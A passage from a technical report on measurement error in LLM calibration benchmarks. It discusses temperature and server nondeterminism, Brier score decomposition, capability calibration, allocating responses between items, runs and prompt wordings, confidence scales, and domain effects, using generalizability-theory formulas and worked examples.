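Setting the temperature to zero makes repeated runs agree, or nearly agree, but it doesn't make the score a better estimate of how the model performs in ordinary use. Suppose every answer is a single token and, with sampling, a model gets half the questions right 60% of the time and the other half right 40% of the time. Its accuracy is 0.5, and its score on a randomly chosen question has a variance of 0.25, of which 0.01 comes from differences between questions and 0.24 from differences between runs. At temperature zero, the model always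 gets the first half right and the second half wrong. Its accuracy is still 0.5, but all the variance now comes from differences between questions. The total is still 0.25 because the variance of a right-or-wrong score depends only on accuracy.

Switching from sampled answers to temperature zero can change a model's calibration without changing its accuracy. Suppose that, when sampled, a model has a 60% chance of answering each item correctly in one half of a test and a 40% chance in the other half. If it gives confidences of 0.6 and 0.4, it is perfectly calibrated for sampled answers. If it then gets the first half all right and the second half all wrong at temperature zero, the same confidences have an ECE of 0.4, although the Brier score improves from 0.24 to 0.16. A calibration score measured at temperature zero therefore applies only to that setting.

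Many current models don't let users set the temperature. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of models taking an economics exam, notes that Microsoft lists temperature as unsupported for reasoning models on its Azure service. OpenAI's own interface rejects requests that set it, but the same requests succeed through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. The setting has no effect on DeepSeek's reasoning model, according to DeepSeek's documentation, or on Claude 5 Sonnet, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. A benchmark that requests temperature zero from every model may therefore be comparing some models at zero with others that are still sampling.

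Hosted models can also differ between runs even when the setting works. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces this mainly to server load. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. That order can change with the number of requests the server processes together, which depends on how many requests other customers are sending. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can decide which one the model outputs, and the rest of the response may then diverge.

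The company requested 1,000 responses about the physicist Richard Feynman from one large open model at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". After the company rewrote the calculations so that the number of simultaneous requests no longer affected them, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, an improved version of this method took 42 seconds instead of 26. People who run a model on their own hardware can use this method, but customers of a hosted service usually can't.

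Token confidence varies for the same reason, even when the answer stays the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks, and the token probabilities fluctuated between identical requests. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared several kinds of hardware and found that such shifts were negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8, where the model is unsure of its answer.

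### What a single run does to the Brier score

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability $m$ and gives confidence $s$ whichever answer it produces. The squared difference is $(1-s)^2$ when the answer is right and $s^2$ when it is wrong, so its expected value in one run is:

$$m(1-s)^2 + (1-m)s^2 = (s-m)^2 + m(1-m)$$

The first term on the right is the error in the confidence, and the second comes from the randomness of the answer. With $m = 0.7$ and a perfect confidence of 0.7, the first term is zero but the expected Brier score is still 0.21. A model that gives 0.9 is clearly overconfident, but its expected score is only slightly worse, at 0.25.

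Averaging the Brier scores of many runs doesn't remove the 0.21, because every run has the same expected score. This affects comparisons between models, even those with the same accuracy. If one model has a 70% chance of answering each question correctly, and another is always right on 70% of questions and always wrong on the rest, both have an accuracy of 0.7. But if each gives its exact chance of being right as its confidence, the first has an expected Brier score of 0.21 and the second has a score of 0.

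The amount of run noise also depends on the metric. The variance between runs of one question is $m(1-m)$ for the overconfidence gap and $m(1-m)(2s-1)^2$ for the Brier score. When $m = 0.7$, the gap's variance is 0.21 at any confidence, while the Brier score's is 0.034 at a confidence of 0.7 and 0.134 at 0.9. Overconfidence can therefore make a model's Brier score vary more between runs, in addition to making it worse.

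Other kinds of score show similar contrasts. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for things to do with a plastic bottle, using ten prompts and 100 runs of each. Variation between runs made up 11% of the variance in the ideas' originality and 34% in their number. An estimate of run noise for one metric is therefore a poor guide to another, even when the responses are the same.

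### Scoring confidence against many responses

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, remove the $m(1-m)$ term by comparing the model's confidence $s$ with its accuracy $m$ over many responses to the same question. They call this capability calibration. Its Brier score is the average of $(s-m)^2$, so a model with $s = m = 0.7$ scores zero.

The study tested three open models, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, on seven datasets covering factual questions, mathematics and general exams. For stated confidence, each model was given only the question and estimated how likely it was to answer correctly. gpt-oss-20b scored 0.019 on MATH-500, while Qwen3-8B scored 0.467 on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions of which it answered only 3% correctly. Random confidences would have scored 0.311.

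$m$ cannot be observed directly, so the study estimated it from 100 responses per question. To check whether 100 was enough, it collected 200 responses and drew subsets of 10 to 190, in steps of 10, repeating each draw 1,000 times. At 100 responses, the Brier scores and the ranking of methods for reading confidence were stable, and in many cases fewer responses were enough. The test ranked methods within one model, which is easier than ranking models.

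With $k$ responses, the expected score for a question is $(s-m)^2 + m(1-m)/k$. At $m = 0.7$ the second term is 0.21 for one response, 0.021 for ten and 0.0021 for 100. The study also gives a correction for this term, which is to subtract $\hat m(1-\hat m)/(k-1)$, where $\hat m$ is the observed share of right answers. This makes the score unbiased with as few as two responses per question. The correction differs between models, so it could change their ranking, but it is the same for every method of reading confidence from one model, so it can't change how those methods rank.

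Capability calibration concerns whether the model can answer a question, while the usual kind concerns whether a particular answer is right. If a model gets a question right 70% of the time, the ideal confidence before it answers is 0.7, but once it has written a wrong answer, the ideal confidence in that answer is 0. Capability calibration helps someone decide which model should receive a question or how many attempts to allow, while the usual kind helps them decide whether to accept the answer they have.

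Confidence Bench and most other calibration tests measure the second kind. On these tests, a model can reduce the $m(1-m)$ penalty by reporting lower confidence in the runs where its answer is bad. Replacing the usual score with the capability score would leave this skill unmeasured.

The capability score still depends on temperature. When Yang, Wu and colleagues lowered the temperature of gpt-oss-20b from 1 to 0.25 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the Brier score for stated confidence rose from 0.120 to 0.186, while accuracy stayed at about 65%. They found that the ranking of confidence methods mostly stayed the same at lower temperatures.

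### New items or more runs

Adding a new item reduces both question noise and run noise, but repeating an item reduces only run noise. If every response costs the same and new items are free, one run per item gives the most precise estimate of an ordinary average such as the Brier score. The table shows ways to divide 600 responses per model between items and repeats in the invented example. The standard errors don't include variation from the choice of prompt, because the prompt is fixed.

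| Items | Runs per item | Standard error for a level | Standard error for a ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1 | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| 300 | 2 | 0.015 | 0.013 |
| 200 | 3 | 0.019 | 0.015 |
| 60 | 10 | 0.033 | 0.026 |

The third row matches the design of Confidence Bench, which used 200 items and three runs. Using 600 items once each would have cut the standard error for a ranking by about a third.

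*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) tested this choice with a D-study in which items accounted for about 80% of the variance. Running everything three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as the D-study's recommended allocation, whatever the budget. The recommended allocation added items first, then prompts once the items ran out.

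Analysts can also overstate their evidence by treating repeats as independent results. Zhou and colleagues had 495 responses per model and prompt, but treating them as independent made the confidence intervals about half as wide as they should have been for a claim about new problems.

New items are rarely free, because somebody has to write and check them. If an item costs $c_p$ and a response costs $c_g$, Zhou and colleagues show that the best number of runs is:

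$$R^* = \sqrt{\frac{\text{run noise}}{\text{question noise}} \times \frac{c_p}{c_g}}$$

In the invented example, if an item costs as much as 50 responses, four runs per item is best for estimating a level. The choice isn't critical, because spending the same money on one run per item would raise the standard error by only about 8%. Two runs beat one when an item costs more than about six responses. If run noise were four times question noise, as in Wang's comparisons on MATH500, the best number would be 14 for items that cost as much as 50 responses.

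Repeated runs are the only option if the claim concerns a fixed set, such as a company's 50 standard customer questions. Question noise then doesn't count as error, and running each question four times instead of once halves the standard error. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) recommends a short pilot on every question, followed by more runs on the questions whose results varied most. The pilot needs enough runs to detect that variation, because a question the model gets right half the time will give the same result twice in half of all two-run pilots.

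Stopping early can save many of these runs. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a method from the UK AI Security Institute that keeps sampling where uncertainty is high and stops where estimates are precise. In an evaluation with 200 items and ten planned runs of each, the method cut the number of planned responses by 57% to 97% across nine settings without changing the overall conclusions.

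Some repeats are also necessary to measure run noise. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, consider 880 coding tasks with five planned runs of each. If each task has the same outcome on every run, one run per task gives the exact score, but those runs alone can't show that outcomes don't vary. With 1,100 responses in total, they ran every task once and a random 220 tasks a second time. If the two runs of these tasks rarely disagree, a narrower interval is justified for the score on all the planned runs. The method gave narrower intervals on average than sampling 1,100 responses at random for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 31%. Zhou and colleagues similarly recommend a pilot with two or three runs.

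More repeats than this can be better for measuring capability calibration. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering each question correctly and always states a confidence of 0.7. With 1,000 responses, the corrected capability score has a standard error of 0.009 from two runs on 500 items, but 0.003 from ten runs on 100 items. The advantage of more repeats shrinks, and can reverse, if the error in the model's confidence varies a lot between items.

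When no more items are available and the claim covers other prompt wordings, running a new prompt is usually better than repeating the same one, because it samples variation in wording as well as random variation between runs. In the invented example with 200 items, running the same prompt a second time lowers the standard error for a ranking from 0.022 to 0.021, while running a second prompt once lowers it to 0.018.

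## Prompt wording and the way confidence is asked for

Most calibration benchmarks give every model the same prompt, containing a question, instructions for answering it and a request for confidence. Someone repeating the test could reword the question, for example from "What is the capital of Australia?" to "Which city is Australia's capital?" They could also reword the request for confidence, from "How likely is your answer to be right, from 0 to 100?" to "Give the probability that your answer is correct, from 0 to 100." Or they could change the measurement protocol by asking for a number from 0 to 20, or by reading token probabilities instead of asking.

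A G-study should treat changes in wording differently from changes in the response scale or the method of reading confidence, rather than grouping them all as prompt sensitivity. Equivalent wordings are plausibly a random sample from a large set, because a benchmark's designer could just as well have picked another paraphrase and few readers care which one was used. Designers don't choose a response scale this way, and a new scale or method of reading confidence may measure something else, so it is better to fix both and state them as part of any claim about calibration.

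### Rewording usually changes confidence only a little

Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, reworded the instruction around each question in ten ways, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". They tested 11 models and ten ways of obtaining confidence on 1,000 questions from each of four factual question sets. For every question, they calculated the standard deviation of the confidence across wordings. Their score is 1 minus the average of these standard deviations, so a score of 1 means that wording made no difference to confidence.

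On SciQ, nine of the ten methods scored at least 0.94 and the other scored 0.89. Stated confidence scored 0.99 on SciQ and 0.98 on PopQA, another of the four sets, so it typically varied by 0.01 or 0.02 between wordings. The calculation left out any wording that changed the meaning of the model's answer. Rewording could have a larger effect on a benchmark score, because it can also turn right answers into wrong ones.

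Stated confidence was stable partly because it responded to very little. Xia and colleagues also had each model answer the same question ten times and compared its confidence in answers that meant different things. After allowing for the variation among equivalent answers, stated confidence differed by only about 0.03 on SciQ and 0.07 on PopQA. The ECE of stated confidence on PopQA was 0.61, which is very poor. A model that gave a confidence of 90 every time would get a perfect stability score, and in general the stability scores had little relation to calibration.

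There is less evidence on rewording the request for confidence. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) tested two variations with GPT-5.2 on MMLU questions. Telling the model to act as a well-calibrated forecaster barely changed how well its confidence separated right from wrong answers, and reversing the labels at the two ends of the scale made the separation slightly worse. Meyer and colleagues' rewordings, described in the first section, changed individual confidences by 0.043 to 0.084 on average. A test of one model can't show whether a wording helps some models more than others, which matters for ranking them.

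### A high correlation can hide a change in level

One common check on a new wording is to correlate its confidences with those from the old wording. A high correlation means that the model tends to be more confident about the same items under both wordings, but its confidence could still be higher overall under one of them, because a correlation ignores any difference between the two averages.

Suppose a new wording adds 0.1 to every confidence in the ten-answer example from the first section. The correlation between the old and new confidences is exactly 1, and AUROC stays at 0.69. But the overconfidence gap rises from 0.14 to 0.24 and the Brier score from 0.244 to 0.282. In general, if a wording adds $\delta$ to every confidence without changing the answers, the gap rises by $\delta$ and the Brier score changes by:

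$$2\delta \times \text{gap} + \delta^2$$

Because the change in Brier score depends on the model's original overconfidence gap, a wording that raises every model's confidence equally can change their ranking by Brier score. Suppose a wording adds 0.08 to the confidence of two models, one with a gap of 0.10 and the other with a gap of −0.04. The first model's Brier score gets worse by 0.022, while the second's stays the same. Both gaps rise by 0.08, so the effect cancels when the models are compared by gap. When they are compared by Brier score, part of the effect remains as a model-by-prompt interaction.

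Real correlations between confidences under two wordings are below 1, but the resulting item-to-item differences are a less serious problem than a shift common to all items. Suppose confidences have a standard deviation of 0.15 under both wordings and correlate at 0.85. Apart from any common shift, the change on a single item has a standard deviation of about 0.08. If these changes are unrelated between items, their average over 200 items has a standard deviation of about 0.006. Averaging over more items would not reduce a common shift of 0.08.

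The stability score that Xia and colleagues use has a similar limitation. Token confidence scored 0.94 on SciQ, so it varied by about 0.06 per question. If confidence rose on some questions and fell on others, the average over 1,000 questions would barely change. If it changed in the same direction on most questions, the gap would shift by about as much as the individual confidences did. To distinguish these cases, a study has to report the mean confidence under each wording as well as the correlation or the standard deviation.

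### The text before the answer changes token confidence

Changes in protocol can have much larger effects. To isolate one such change, Kim and Kang tested five open models on four sets of questions, giving 20 settings of 734 to 1,155 items each. They first prompted each model for its best guess and the probability that the guess was correct. They then kept the answer, the stated confidence and the mark unchanged, and recalculated the token confidence with different text in front of the answer.

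In the bare context, that text was only the question and the label "Answer:". In the original context, it was the full prompt that had produced the answer, followed by the label "Guess:". These are the averages over the 20 settings:

| Measure | Bare context | Original context |
|---|---|---|
| Mean token confidence | 0.149 | 0.732 |
| ECE of token confidence | 0.309 | 0.308 |
| ECE of stated confidence | 0.433 | 0.433 |
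| AUROC of token confidence | 0.568 | 0.757 |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.702 | 0.702 |

The average ECE of token confidence hardly changed, but there were large changes in individual settings. In the bare context, the difference in ECE between stated and token confidence averaged 0.304 in absolute value. Switching to the original context changed that difference by an average of 0.287. Which method was better calibrated changed in eight of the 20 settings, and in all eight the 95% intervals excluded a tie in both contexts.

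The ECE changes cancelled on average because the two contexts produced opposite errors. Token confidence was too low in 18 of the 20 settings in the bare context, and too high in all 20 in the original context. High confidence suits accurate models better, so the original context gave the better ECE in eight of the ten settings with accuracy above 0.5 and in none of those with accuracy below 0.5.

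AUROC rose in all 20 settings, so the original context also changed the order of the confidences, and no adjustment that preserves their order could make the two contexts equivalent. The changes in ECE are unlikely to be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the change excluded zero in 19 settings. More items would make each context's ECE more precise but would not make the two converge.

Most of the effect came from the instructions. Moving the label "Answer:" from the end of the user's message to the start of the model's reply only slightly changed stated confidence's lead in AUROC over token confidence, from 0.134 to 0.153. When an instruction to give only a short guess was added, token confidence led by 0.019, and with the full original prompt it led by 0.055. A chat model given only a question may well start its reply with a full sentence, which would make a short answer improbable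 as the next text even when that sentence would almost certainly contain the answer.

The choice of baseline therefore affects how large the problem looks. When the baseline was the prompt that asks for a short guess, switching to the original context moved the ECE comparison by only 0.113, and no change in which method did better could be distinguished from chance. Neither the bare question nor the short-guess prompt mentions confidence, so a report that says only "we did not ask for confidence" doesn't identify which prompt was used.

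Kim and Kang also found smaller effects when models chose from listed options on two of the question sets. The difference in AUROC between the methods changed by 0.043 on average, and the same method always did better. The difference in ECE changed by 0.057 or less for four of the five models, but by 0.148 and 0.343 for the fifth. The main experiment used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the effect also appeared in four larger models with up to 72 billion.

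The rule for marking answers is also part of the protocol. Requiring an exact match with the reference answer, instead of accepting an answer that contains it or is contained in it, changed the difference in ECE between token and stated confidence by 0.181 in the bare context and by 0.005 in the original one. The stricter rule lowered accuracy. In the bare context, this brought accuracy closer to the low token confidences and further from the high stated ones. In the original context, both kinds of confidence were already too high, so both ECEs rose by about the same amount.

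Wording also affects the confidence a model states in an answer it is given. On TriviaQA, models gave 0.114 more confidence to the reference spelling of a correct answer than to another accepted spelling. Across all the question sets, they gave only 0.056 more confidence to a correct answer than to a plausible wrong answer from another model, so spelling could affect stated confidence more than correctness does.

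Kim and Kang recommend choosing the context in which people will use the score, because no context is neutral. For a model that checks its own answer before giving it, that context is the prompt that produced the answer. A confidence threshold from one context doesn't carry over to another, since changing the context moved mean token confidence from 0.149 to 0.732.

### The response scale

The scale a model is given also affects its stated confidence. Dai and Wang tested six models on MMLU, mathematics problems and questions about common misconceptions. On the usual scale from 0 to 100, each model's three most frequent confidence values made up 78% to 92% of its responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 on 68% of questions, and was right on 79% of those.

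The confidence scales were compared by metacognitive efficiency, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, relative to how well the model does the task. A value of 1 means the confidence uses all the information available. With a seventh model added, all seven had higher efficiency on a scale from 0 to 20 than on one from 0 to 100. Going from 0–100 to 0–20 raised GPT-5.2's efficiency from 0.92 to 0.95 and LLaMA-4-Maverick's from 0.82 to 0.89. Every model had its lowest efficiency on a scale from 0 to 5.

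Part of this effect could come from the calculation, which divides confidences into high and low at 0.9 or 0.95. A coarse scale has few values near those thresholds. On a scale from 0 to 5, only a rating of 5 converts to a confidence above 0.9, while on a scale from 0 to 20, both 19 and 20 do. The result is also about discrimination, so it doesn't show that a 0–20 scale gives better calibration.

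Raising the bottom of the scale reduced efficiency more. On a scale from 60 to 100, GPT-5.2's efficiency fell to 0.69. The models mostly stayed near the top of the scale instead of spreading their responses over the new range. To compare scales, an analyst converts the bottom to 0 and the top to 1, so 90 becomes a confidence of 0.9 on the usual scale but 0.75 on this one. A model that gives 90 on both scales and gets 80% of its answers right would be overconfident by 0.10 on the usual scale and underconfident by 0.05 on this one.

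Mild changes to the scale affected the models' scores more than their ranks. The seven models ranked in the same order on the 0–20 and 0–100 scales, except for a tie. On the 60–100 scale, however, Qwen3-235B fell from third to fifth of six. Some models also didn't reliably follow unusual scales, such as 3 to 38, where up to 21% of a model's responses were clearly out of range. The benchmark would therefore need a rule for unusable numbers.

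In the test with GPT-5.2, rewording the request did not change the 0–20 scale's advantage of 0.03, so averaging over paraphrases would not have removed the effect of the scale. This supports treating wording and scale as separate sources of variation, although one model and one set of questions are weak evidence.

### Why more items do not help

Extra items do not reduce the model-by-prompt component, as the invented example illustrated earlier. Only extra prompts do. With unlimited items, this component is the only relative error left, so the generalizability coefficient cannot exceed:

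$$G_{\max} = \frac{\sigma^2_m}{\sigma^2_m + \sigma^2_{mp}/n_p}$$

In the example, the two components are 0.0009 and 0.0002, so the ceiling is about 0.82 with one prompt, 0.90 with two and 0.96 with five.

The same problem makes confidence intervals for a model's level too narrow. The usual formula calculates the standard error from the variation between items, which leaves out the prompt and model-by-prompt components. This table assumes one prompt and one run, and shows both effects in the example:

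| Items | $G$ for a ranking | How often the usual 95% interval contains the model's true level |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.39 | 93% |
| 200 | 0.64 | 86% |
| 1,000 | 0.78 | 64% |
| 10,000 | 0.81 | 25% |

The true level here is the model's average over all equivalent prompts. Adding items narrows the interval around the model's average for the prompt the benchmark used, rather than around the true level.

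The ceiling for calibration depends on a component that nobody appears to have measured. A value of 0.0002 means that wordings typically shift a model's Brier score by about 0.014 relative to other models. A model with an overconfidence gap of 0.10 would shift that much if its confidence rose by about 0.055 and other models' confidence didn't. Meyer and colleagues found individual changes in confidence of about this size, but not necessarily all in one direction. Xia and colleagues found that stated confidence was stable, which is in line with a typical rise of only 0.02. In that case, the component would be about 0.00002 and the ceiling 0.98.

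A benchmark can reduce the problem without collecting more responses by using ten wordings, each for a random 20 of the 200 items, instead of one wording for all of them. Every model must get the same wording on the same item, so that differences in difficulty still cancel. In the example, this raises $G$ from 0.64 to 0.74. However, an analyst can no longer separate an item's effect from the effect of combining it with a particular wording, so this design suits the final benchmark better than the G-study.

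### Intervals that get worse with more data

Solomon Messing's *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* calls the combined effect of all these sources total evaluation error. Messing tested the usual formula in a simulation where the prompt, the temperature and the judge (a model that marks responses) all affected the score. The simple analysis scored each item once, under one randomly chosen combination of the three, and calculated the standard error from the items alone. Its 95% interval contained the true average 45% of the time with 20 items and 5% of the time with 2,000.

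In the simulation, coverage fell as items were added because the interval narrowed while the variation due to prompt, temperature and judge stayed the same. The choice of these three typically moved the average by about 0.23, but the interval shrank from about 0.15 on either side of the estimate with 20 items to about 0.015 with 2,000. Sampling three prompts and including them in the analysis raised coverage to about 52%. Also sampling three judges raised it to about 84%, and adding three temperatures brought it to the intended 95%.

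Messing made the three effects equally large to make each easy to see, so the 5% is not an estimate for real benchmarks. The result was milder in a test on 4,676 real matches from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' responses. Three judges each scored every match with five wordings. Intervals based on one judge and one wording were reasonable with 100 matches, but with 2,000 they contained the average over all 15 combinations only 78% of the time. Judges contributed more of this error than wordings did.

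Intervals that allowed for new judges and wordings contained that average at least 95% of the time. An analyst making a claim about only those 15 combinations can treat the judges and wordings as fixed and use narrower intervals.

### Which wordings count as equivalent

Messing requires the wordings in a random sample of prompts to share the same task, output format and style of reasoning, and to differ only in word choice and sentence structure. In an experiment on MMLU, three models answered 200 questions with several wordings, at three temperatures, eight times each. With four wordings, the components that involve the prompt accounted for 2.7% of the variance of the average score, and differences between items were the main source. With one wording, the prompt's share would be roughly 10%.

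A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so the models wrote longer responses and many were cut off. Messing excluded it because it broke the output format rule. Including it and marking the cut-off responses wrong would have raised the prompt's share from 2.7% to 70%. Someone could report from the same experiment that prompts hardly matter or that they matter most, depending on whether they included that wording.

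A component that accounts for little of the variance in single answers can account for most of the variance in an average over many items. In a breakdown of the variance in single MMLU answers with five prompt wordings, the prompt and model-by-prompt components made up only 2%, while components that shrink with more items made up about 91%. Averaging over 200 items divides the 91% by 200, leaving about 0.5%, but does not reduce the 2%. With a single wording and a fixed mix of subjects, the prompt would therefore account for about four-fifths of the variance in one model's score.

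Rules can also make the set of wordings too narrow. Messing warns that paraphrases written by a language model may resemble one another more than prompts written by different researchers would, in which case a G-study underestimates the prompt component. Asking several people to write the request for confidence independently would be a better test, as long as they keep the same scale and output format.

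The pattern was different for safety scoring. When Messing had judges classify responses as safe or unsafe, their disagreements about particular items accounted for about 44% of the variance, which matters for honesty scores that also rely on judges. Random variation between runs accounted for 28% and differences between items for 18%. Wordings that suited some items better than others accounted for only 4%, and adding more wordings would barely have reduced the error. These experiments measured accuracy and classification. A wording could raise the model's confidence without changing any of its answers, so the results don't show how much variance prompt wording adds to a Brier score or an overconfidence gap.

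Changing the harness, the software that lets a model run commands, falls between paraphrasing a prompt and adopting a new protocol. Messing compared 17 models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 computer tasks, treating six harnesses as if they were six prompts. The model-by-harness effect had a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points. Even with unlimited tasks, two models tested in one harness would need to differ by nearly 10 points to support a general claim at the usual 95% level. The leaderboard's own intervals, which reflect only repeated runs, separated four of the 16 neighbouring pairs of models. When the intervals also accounted for tasks and harnesses, they overlapped for all 16 pairs.

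As with prompts, a company that will use only one harness can treat it as fixed. A developer who tries many wordings and reports the best one can't treat the wording as fixed, because picking the best result favours lucky ones. In the invented example, trying 27 wordings on the same 200 items and reporting the lowest Brier score would improve the reported score by about 0.04 on average, which is more than the standard deviation of 0.03 between the models' real levels.

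### Dividing a budget between items and prompts

Adding prompt wordings isn't always the best use of extra responses. In a study of political ideology scores, Messing found that doubling the items would cut the error variance by about 40%, while adding two wordings to those already in use would cut it by 5% or 6%. On MMLU, following the D-study's recommendations roughly halved the error in estimated accuracy for the same number of responses. Those recommendations favored adding items because the items varied a lot and the wordings varied little. In the invented calibration example, by contrast, a second wording helps: 1,000 responses per model give a $G$ of 0.78 if they all use one wording, and 0.83 if they cover 500 items with two wordings each.

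A pilot can show which case applies. Messing suggests at least 30 items, three wordings and five runs of each combination, or 450 responses for one model. In simulations, three wordings were enough to keep the average error in the estimated prompt component below 4%. But in a single pilot with three wordings, as with three runs, the true standard deviation could plausibly be from half to six times the estimate. The tutorial discussed earlier recommends six to ten wordings, which is safer. Five runs of each are more than most calibration pilots need.

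The ideology study also compared the full experiment with a pilot that used 30 of the 150 items and three of the five wordings. The pilot predicted the error variance to within 6% for one scoring method but underestimated it by about 25% for another. It ranked the main sources of error correctly for both. In simulations, predictions based on variance components from a different model were less accurate. They were off by 55% or more, although the top recommendation was wrong only 9% to 13% of the time. A pilot for a calibration benchmark should therefore use the same models, confidence scale and metric as the planned test.

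## Differences between subject areas and benchmarks

A model's calibration can vary greatly by subject, as the first section showed for Claude Sonnet 4 and o3. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (Steyvers, Belem and Smyth, 2025) tested GPT-4.1-mini on six question sets, asking it to state its confidence in its answers. The model's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.10 on questions about common misconceptions, 0.23 on medicine, 0.33 on law and 0.75 on school mathematics.

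These results come from one model, so they can't show whether the choice of subject would affect a ranking. Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, put the same 750 trivia questions, 500 mathematics problems and 400 logic puzzles to two models and asked for their confidence after each answer:

| Subject | Model | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | GPT-5.4 | 0.194 | 0.203 | 0.606 |
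| Trivia | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.077 | 0.114 | 0.703 |
| Mathematics | GPT-5.4 | 0.315 | 0.330 | 0.751 |
| Mathematics | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.108 | 0.140 | 0.791 |
| Logic | GPT-5.4 | 0.286 | 0.313 | 0.690 |
| Logic | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.472 | 0.456 | 0.695 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had better ECE and Brier scores than GPT-5.4 on trivia and mathematics, but worse ones on logic. The 95% margins for ECE were between 0.02 and 0.06, so the choice of questions is unlikely to explain the reversal. The models' ranking by AUROC did not reverse, although they were almost level on logic.

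### Fixed and random domains

As with prompts, whether subject areas, or domains, add error to a ranking depends on the claim. In a report on calibration in law and medicine, those two domains are fixed. A repeat of the study would use new questions on the same domains, so a model's unusually good calibration in law should count in the ranking. Domains are random if the claim is that one model is better calibrated than another in general, because a repeat could use history and chemistry instead, and a model's advantage in law might then disappear.

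Domains are seldom a random sample, because benchmark designers favour subjects in which answers are easy to mark. The boundaries between domains are also not obvious. When Kale translated the questions into Marathi, calibration stayed largely the same, but it got much worse on 201 new questions about local Marathi news and public information. In that study, calibration depended more on the knowledge a question required than on its language.

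### A domain term in the running example

The invented example has had no domain term so far, which suits a benchmark with a fixed mix of subjects. Suppose that a model's Brier score in a given domain is typically 0.017 better or worse than its overall score and the domain's difficulty would predict. The model-by-domain component is then 0.0003. With $n_d$ domains and $n_i$ items in total, the relative error variance is:

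$$\sigma^2_\delta = \frac{\sigma^2_{md}}{n_d} + \frac{\sigma^2_{mi}}{n_i} + \frac{\sigma^2_{mp}}{n_p} + \frac{\sigma^2_{mip}}{n_i n_p} + \frac{\sigma^2_s}{n_i n_p n_s}$$

For 200 items in one domain, with five prompts and one run of each, the error variance is 0.0003 + 0.00015 + 0.00004 + 0.00001 + 0.00002 = 0.00052. The generalizability coefficient is 0.0009/0.00142, or about 0.63. Spreading the same 200 items over four domains cuts the first term to 0.000075 and raises the coefficient to about 0.75.

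| Design | $G$ if domains are random | $G$ if domains are fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 domain of 200 items | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| 4 domains of 50 items | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| 10 domains of 20 items | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| 1 domain of 1,000 items | 0.71 | 0.94 |

For a general claim about a model's calibration, 200 items from four domains are better than 1,000 from one. With a single domain, the coefficient can't exceed 0.75 (0.0009/0.0012), even with unlimited items and prompts. For a claim about one domain, all the items should come from that domain.

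A G-study confined to one domain would not reveal this problem, because it can't separate a model's general advantage from its advantage in that domain. It would give an estimated model component of 0.0012 and a coefficient of 0.85, but a ranking from another randomly chosen domain would correlate with the first at only about 0.63. For claims about a model's level, the absolute error variance also includes the domain component divided by the number of domains.

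The invented value of 0.0003 may be far too low for subjects as different as trivia and logic. In Kale's results, Claude's Brier score was lower than GPT-5.4's by 0.089 on trivia and 0.190 on mathematics but higher by 0.143 on logic. These three differences have a variance of about 0.029. Each difference includes the domain effects of two models, so the variance component is about half of this, or 0.014 after a small allowance for sampling error. This estimate is very rough because it comes from only two models and three domains, but it is nearly 50 times the invented value. With a component that large, a ranking from one domain would be almost useless for predicting the ranking in another, unless the models differed much more overall than they do in the example.

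Many reports also describe a model's profile, meaning the domains in which it does better or worse than its own average. Measuring a profile reliably takes many more items than ranking models overall. In the example with 50 items per domain, the part of the profile that is specific to the model has a variance of 0.0003, while the error in each domain score has a variance of 0.00072. The reliability of the profile is therefore 0.0003/0.00102, or about 0.29, compared with 0.75 for the overall ranking. Raising it to 0.80 would take 480 items per domain.

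### Subject groups in the Metacognitive Profile Atlas

Jon-Paul Cacioli's *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* is the largest test of such profiles. It covers 33 models and 1,500 MMLU questions, 250 from each of six subject groups. Each model answered with a letter and a confidence from 0 to 100, at temperature zero with one prompt. The metric is AUROC, so the results concern discrimination rather than calibration.

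| Subject group | Mean AUROC over 33 models |
|---|---|
| Applied and professional | 0.750 |
| Factual recall | 0.703 |
| Social and moral | 0.697 |
| Humanities | 0.688 |
| Natural science | 0.662 |
| Formal reasoning | 0.655 |

The top and bottom of this order are stable. Cacioli redrew the items at random 500 times, and the applied group, which includes law, medicine and accounting, came first every time. Formal reasoning was in the bottom two 93% of the time and natural science 92%. The middle is much less certain. The applied group's lead over factual recall was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Difficulty doesn't explain the order in any simple way, since models had the lowest average accuracy in the applied group and the highest in the humanities.

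Other data give some support to the low position of science. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026), also by Cacioli, used token confidence from four smaller models on factual questions. For every model, confidence carried the least information about correctness in science and technology.

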